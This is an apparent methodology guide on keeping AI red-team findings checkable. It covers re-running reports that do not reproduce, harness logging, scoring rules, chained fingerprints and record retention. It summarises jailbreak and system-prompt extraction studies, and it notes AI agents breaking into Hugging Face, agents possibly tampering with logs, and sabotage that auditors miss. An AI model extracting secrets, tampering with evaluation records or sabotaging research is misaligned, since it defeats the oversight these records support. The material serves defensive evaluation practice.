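If all five premises hold, a clean re-run is good evidence that the behaviour is rarer than the team claimed, but it doesn't show that the behaviour never happened. If the bakery's assistant revealed the flavour once in March, that remains true even if it keeps the secret in 1,000 replies in June. To reject the original event, the developer needs a reason to think that the transcript is forged, altered or misread, such as a server log with a different reply. If nobody can check the archive's integrity,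 it is harder for either side to settle whether the transcript is accurate.

### When a red team blames randomness

A red team can misuse the same facts by answering every failed check with "the model is random, so keep trying". In July 2026, the security company Mindgard said that a simple prompt made Grok produce sexual and violent images. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when its journalists tried the prompt, and that Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually work. Mindgard may well be right, and it shared a video of the prompt working, but the article gives no success rate. Without one, further refusals can't count as evidence against the claim, however many there are.

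If the red team and the developer both count their attempts, they can test whether chance explains their different results. Suppose the red team logged 5 successes in 20 attempts and the developer then got none in 60. If all 80 attempts had the same chance of success, the probability that all five successes would fall among the team's 20 is about one in 1,550. The results probably differ for some reason other than luck, such as a difference in the inputs, the system, the judge or how honestly the results were recorded. If the team had logged only one success in 20, the probability would be one in four, and luck would be a good explanation.

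This calculation works only if the team kept records of its failed attempts. If it made 400 attempts and reported only the 20 most favorable, the claimed rate of 25% was wrong, and the developer's clean result is much less surprising.

A team that blames an unannounced model update when an attack no longer works should also have to support that claim. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, though it works only where the company reveals token probabilities. A team that recorded a baseline during its test can check later whether the model has changed. A change would make the team's explanation plausible, but it wouldn't prove that the update stopped this particular attack.

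### What to do with a report that does not reproduce

1. Read the transcript and apply the team's own rule for success. Look for the same conversation in the server logs. If it is there, the behaviour happened, and re-runs can only show how often it happens. If the harm is severe, start on a fix without waiting for them.
2. Compare the inputs, model version, settings, filters and judge with those in the original test, and ask the team for anything missing. Use the old version if it still exists.
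3. Choose the number of runs from the lowest rate that fits the team's count. The bakery's 6 successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a rate as low as 1.4%, which calls for about 215 runs. Agree on the number and the judge with the team before starting.
4. Keep the original temperature, and include an attack that is known to work, to check that the harness can detect a success.
5. If the behaviour still doesn't appear, try new inputs aimed at the same weakness.
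6. Close the report as "changed since the test" if the old version shows the behaviour and the new one doesn't, as "rarer than reported" if enough matched runs were clean, or as "unable to test" if a necessary record or model is missing. Call it "false" only if the logs or a re-scoring contradict the original evidence.

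## Practices that keep findings checkable

When a developer has to close a report as "unable to test", the red team could often have kept the missing record with little effort during the exercise. Suppose the bakery has repaired its assistant, and the red team is planning 300 new attempts to find out whether customers can still get it to reveal the secret flavour.

### Before the test

Before the first attempt, the team writes down the claim, the number of attempts (here, 300) and what counts as an attempt. It also numbers every attempt in advance. In this case, an attempt is a single chat of up to 20 messages, even if it crashes. If the team decided these things later, it could count a failed chat and a successful follow-up as one attempt or two, depending on which gave the better figure.

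The rule for counting an attack as successful needs the same care. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) set out to test 363 language models. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an instruction to protect it, and an AI agent steered by a researcher tried to talk the model into revealing the code. They counted an attack as successful only if the exact code appeared in a reply. No model writes such a code by accident, so this rule avoids mistakes like counting "quince minutes" as a leak. But it misses a code that a model reveals in pieces or in disguise, and a model that reveals a meaningless code might still protect a credit card number. Serpa and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

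They also state what each result means. If a model reveals the code, it has put a user's request above its instructions at least once. If it doesn't, the only certain conclusion is that these attempts failed. A team that writes down these interpretations before it has any results will find it harder to overstate its findings later.

Next, the team checks that the test can work. Shaw, whose audit found attack texts that never reached the agent, built a harness that looks for this kind of fault before a run. It rejects a test scenario if the place for the attack text doesn't exist, or if the agent's ordinary task would never lead it to read that text. It rejects a success rule that refers to a nonexistent tool or database column, because no attack could satisfy it. It also rejects an ordinary task that the agent couldn't complete with the files provided. A scenario with all of these faults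 can still run without an error message.

The bakery can test delivery by sending a 2,000-character message that ends with a simple question. If the assistant doesn't answer the question, the harness may be cutting messages short. The team can test detection by telling a copy of the assistant to reveal the flavour freely, in English, in French and by description, and checking whether the judge flags it each time. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring fault that led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on HCAST, a well-known set of tasks for agents.

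### During the test

The harness should record everything automatically, as the platform at Generative Red Team 2 did, and the tested system should have no access to the records. In Serpa and colleagues' study, one local program was the only permitted route to the models. It added the system prompt, passed on the messages, and saved every request and reply to a database with a timestamp. It also hid the code from the attacking agent so the agent couldn't carry it from one model's chat into another's.

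When a server was too busy, the program tried again after 10, 30 and 60 seconds. It recorded other server failures as errors and never counted them as successes. The database saves each entry completely or not at all, so a crash can't leave a partial entry.

This design is weakest in its protection against the attacking agent, which had also written the harness from the researcher's specification. The protection was a written rule that agents must never open the folder containing the database. The researcher reviewed the transcripts of every session and found that none of the agent's successes relied on forbidden material. Even so, given the break-in at Hugging Face, a team that gives an agent tools should also keep the records on a separate machine or under an account that the agent can't use.

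The harness should copy each message immediately before sending it to the model, so that the record shows what the system received. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, stores both the user's original request and the prompt the model received, so a reader can compare them. UK AISI's harness, Inspect, by default keeps the raw requests and replies only for the first few calls to each model and for every call that ends in an error. UK AISI's *Log Files* says this is enough to check that the expected messages are being sent, and describes a setting that keeps every call.

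A red team should log every raw request, because a fault may affect only some inputs. For example, if the harness cuts long messages to 500 characters, the first few requests won't reveal this if their messages are short. Even a complete log shows only what left the harness, and the provider may add instructions after that.

Inspect automatically saves much of the configuration. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log includes the versions of the test code and software packages, the model's settings, and whether the code had uncommitted changes. Without a record of uncommitted changes, a reader could download the stated version and unknowingly run different code from what was tested. If someone changes a setting during the run, the log records who changed it, when and why. It also has a field for cases where a fallback model took over.

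The team can lose less in a crash by running fewer attempts at once. UK AISI warns that if all 100 attempts in a test run together, an interruption may leave very few or no finished attempts to recover.

### After the test

The team first compares its plan with its log. Of the 363 models on Serpa and colleagues' list, 296 revealed the code and 50 did not. The researchers discarded the other 17, which they could not test, for example because the model produced only audio. These counts cover the whole list, so a reader can calculate the success rate as 81.5% of all 363 models or 85.5% of the 346 that gave usable replies.

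The agent also got the code from four models released after the researchers had fixed the list. The paper rightly reports these successes separately, because adding them without adding every other new model the agent tried would inflate the success rate.

The bakery's log contains 288 complete transcripts. For each of the other 12 attempts, it has only a numbered entry with the start time, because the harness crashed before saving anything else. The keyword rule does not find "quince" in any of the 288 transcripts.

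Somebody then has to read transcripts. The guide by Dubois and colleagues recommends reading a random sample and others chosen deliberately, such as transcripts from each verdict, runs that nearly hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may show that the agent found a shortcut. CAISI, which contributed several of its practices to that guide, describes using AI tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

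The team needs the targeted search to find faults and the random sample to estimate how often they occur. Suppose the keyword rule missed two leaks among the bakery's 288 transcripts. A person who reads 60 at random has only a 37% chance of finding at least one of them. Searching for "fruit" and "pear" may find them much faster, but the results would exaggerate how often the judge makes mistakes.

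Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals with phrases such as "sorry" and "not able", but the models refused in too many other ways. They replaced the search with a model judge, whose labels matched a human's in 99% of cases. While checking the results, they noticed that some agents abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, so they expanded their definition of a refusal.

A single researcher labelled the examples, which is reasonable for refusals but wouldn't be for a vaguer quality such as harmfulness. For such qualities, the guide recommends several labellers, ideally without access to the judge's verdicts. It also recommends checking cases that the judge did not flag, to find what it misses. If a team changes the definition after such a check, it should test the new version on fresh transcripts, since the old ones helped to shape it.

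Even extensive logs and careful readers may not be enough to catch deliberate deception. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors with extensive logs did little better than chance at spotting sabotaged research.

If the team excludes any attempts, it should say which ones and why, and keep the transcripts. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes an Inspect command that removes an attempt from the results, records who removed it and why, and keeps the transcript and earlier score in the log. The command overwrites the original log file, so the team should save a copy first.

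Finally, the team stores a manifest. Shaw's manifest lists the model, the defence under test, the code version, the software packages, the time, and a fingerprint of the full scenario set. Each run also produces a trace with every tool call and its result, the final answer, and the rule for success. The trace records any call the defence blocks, so a reader can tell an attack the defence stopped from one the agent never attempted. Shaw could redo most of the paper's analyses from these files without running a model again.

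### A minimum record

A team that uses other software can keep the same information in two simple tables. The first describes the whole exercise and serves as its manifest.

| Field | The bakery's entry | Fault it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Customers can get the secret flavour from the repaired assistant | Choosing the claim after seeing the results |
| Unit and plan | One chat of up to 20 messages, crashes included; 300 planned | Lost attempts; rates that count different things |
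| Success rule | The assistant reveals the flavour before the tester names it | Comparing results that used different standards |
| Judge | Keyword rule 1 ("quince"), then rule 2 (adds translations and descriptions) | Unexplained changes in the score |
| Testers | Four people, told to find out next month's flavour, using only the public website | Mistaking an untested harm for an absent one |
| System | Crumb 2.1, supplied by Oven Cloud, 2 to 6 June | Re-running the test on a different model |
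| Configuration | Saved copies of the system prompt and settings; output filter on; stock database connected | Crediting the model with the filter's work |
| Software | Harness version 14, no uncommitted changes; package list attached | Repeating the test with different code |
| Totals | 288 transcripts, 12 crashes without one, no exclusions | Hiding broken runs among the failures |
| Last fingerprint | c03d…, sent to the bakery's accountant on 6 June | Unnoticed changes to the archive |

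The second table has one entry for each attempt.

| Field | Entry for attempt 41 | Fault it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and times | 41; 3 June, 10:14:07 to 10:21:52 UTC | Attempts that vanish; guesses about the order of events |
| Tester and goal | Tester C; secret flavour | Transcripts whose purpose nobody can work out |
| Inputs | All 12 messages, copied as they left the harness | Shortened, translated or paraphrased messages |
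| Outputs | All replies, tool calls, tool results and errors | A leak with no visible source; verdicts that nobody can check |
| Ending | Tester gave up | Counting a crash as resistance |
| Verdict | Rule 1: no leak. Rule 2: leak ("a fuzzy yellow relative of the pear") | Losing the old verdict when the judge changes |
| Fingerprints | Attempt 40: 71ab…; attempt 41: 8e52… | Later edits to the transcript |

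Not every finding needs all of this. A claim that the assistant gave away the flavour once, for example, doesn't depend on the totals.

### Chained fingerprints and signatures

A separate fingerprint for each transcript can show that somebody has changed it. A chain of fingerprints also protects the order of the transcripts. The harness calculates each new fingerprint from the new transcript together with the previous fingerprint:

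*hᵢ* = *H*(*rᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*),

where *rᵢ* is the transcript of attempt *i*, *H* is the hash function, and *hᵢ* is the resulting fingerprint. If a spell-checker changes one word in attempt 41, its fingerprint no longer matches. Neither do those of attempts 42 to 300, because each depends on the one before. Removing or swapping transcripts in the middle of the chain has the same effect.

Anyone who controls the whole archive can change attempt 41 and then recalculate the rest of the chain. The team prevents this by giving the last fingerprint to an outsider, such as the bakery's accountant, who needs to keep only one short string. Serpa and colleagues stored a fingerprint next to each saved list of models and checked it whenever their software read the list. As they point out, this catches accidental damage or an edit that leaves the fingerprint unchanged. Someone who changes both the list and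 its fingerprint can still avoid detection.

The harness digitally signs each transcript with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the transcript was signed with that key and hasn't changed since. The tested agent must not have access to the private key, or it could sign false records.

Neither method can prove that the records were accurate or complete when the harness made them, and separate fingerprints can't either. If the harness sends 500 characters but logs 2,000, it will sign the wrong input, and every later check will succeed.

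Numbering attempts and recording each one as it starts makes crashes visible, but can't reveal a second set of tests that someone ran on another computer. A fingerprint the accountant received on 6 June shows that the archive existed by that date, but not that the chats took place on the dates in the log.

### Repairing a flawed finding

Suppose the bakery writes in the first draft of its report, "The repaired assistant never reveals secrets." This claim may have seemed safe because the keyword rule found no leaks in 288 transcripts. A reviewer then finds that attempt 41 contradicts the claim.

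The easiest repair is to re-score the stored replies. The team applies its second rule, which counts translations and descriptions as leaks, and finds two leaks, so the claim of "never" is wrong. Re-scoring works here because the messages arrived, the harness saved the full replies, and only the verdicts were wrong.

Re-scoring can't help with the 12 crashed attempts. The team can make 12 new ones but should report them separately, because they will show how the assistant behaves now, not what happened in the lost chats. A re-run is the right fix when the original inputs never reached the system or the harness saved no outputs.

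The team can also bound the effect of the missing records. The total is 2 in 300 (0.7%) if none of the 12 crashed attempts contained a leak, and 14 in 300 (4.7%) if all of them did. With a 95% Wilson interval at each end, the range for the underlying rate widens to between 0.2% and 7.7%.

Then the team narrows the claim to what it tested. It looked for one secret, so it can't say anything about customers' addresses. Its testers used the public website with the output filter on, so it doesn't know how the assistant would behave without the filter. A corrected version might read:

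> Between 2 and 6 June, four testers tried 300 times to get the secret flavour from the repaired assistant through the public website, with its output filter on. The assistant revealed the flavour in two of the 288 attempts that have transcripts. The other 12 attempts crashed and left no transcript, so the share of all 300 attempts that leaked the flavour is between 0.7% and 4.7%. The testers did not try to obtain other secrets.

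A finding narrowed to what the archive supports is less impressive, but readers can check each number and see which questions the test left open. The team should publish the narrower version alongside the original and explain what changed. It should withdraw the finding if the archive can't support even a narrow version, for example if the archive contains only a percentage and nobody can establish whether the attacks reached the target.

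Serpa and colleagues found that 296 of the 363 models on one company's list revealed a meaningless code at least once. They say in the text that they don't estimate a rate for any wider population, but their title, "Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets", sounds like a claim about language models in general.

The paper also warns against ranking the attack methods by their number of successes. Once a model had revealed the code, the researchers took it off the list, so they tried later methods only on models that had resisted the earlier ones. A method used late could be the best and still have few successes. To compare methods, the researchers would have to try each one on the same models.

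### What the EU code asks for

Some developers have an official reason to keep such records: the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). The Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. Following the code is voluntary, but according to CSET, regulators will assume that a company that follows it complies with the EU's AI Act, which gives companies a strong incentive to sign.

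The code calls for evaluations that others can reproduce. METR (2025) lists reproducibility alongside internal and external validity in a template for company safety policies based on the code. A test has internal validity if it measures what it is supposed to, and external validity if its results also hold outside the test.

Companies that follow the EU's AI Code of Practice keep their safety and risk-management records for at least ten years and their serious-incident reports for at least five, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Most commercial models don't remain available for ten years, so by the end of that period an inspector may be able to re-score the archived replies but not repeat the test on the same model.

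### The cost of keeping everything

Storage is the easiest cost to reduce, so it is a poor reason to discard failed attempts. UK AISI says that Inspect's log files can reach several gigabytes, largely because an agent's software sends the whole history to the model again at every step. If each step adds one message, saving every request in full means storing 1 + 2 + … + 1,000, or about 500,000, messages for a run of 1,000 steps. Storing each message once and referring back to it reduces this to 1,000. In typical agent tests, this method and better compression together made Inspect's logs about ten times smaller, with much larger savings on long runs.

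Privacy is harder to protect. A red team's logs can contain customers' addresses, testers' names and passwords for the test equipment. UK AISI warns that one of Inspect's debugging options can copy private data, such as model access keys, into error reports. Teams can replace names and addresses with labels in the copies that most readers see, but the original could still leak at any time during a ten-year retention period.

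The most serious risk comes from archives of dangerous attacks. A good archive lists the attacks that worked, the exact system they worked on and how often they succeeded, which is what a criminal would want. It may also contain the harmful answers. Encryption and a short list of authorised readers reduce the risk, as does storing the successful attacks separately from the manifest and totals, which more people need to see. Shaw released the harness and the method but is withholding the full set of attacks and the results for each scenario until the final version of the paper is public.

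Serpa and colleagues put their records in a private repository at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into. Their archive contains meaningless codes, so a thief would gain little beyond the methods used to obtain them. A team that had tested whether a model would help with biological weapons would need much stronger protection than a private repository on a shared service.

For answers that dangerous, a team might have an independent expert score the reply, then destroy the reply and keep its fingerprint, the verdict and the rest of the record. If a copy turned up later, the team could use the fingerprint to check whether it was genuine. But nobody could re-score the destroyed reply, so any mistake by the expert would be permanent. That is a serious drawback for a safety finding, so a team should destroy the reply only when a stolen answer could do more harm than a wrong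 verdict.
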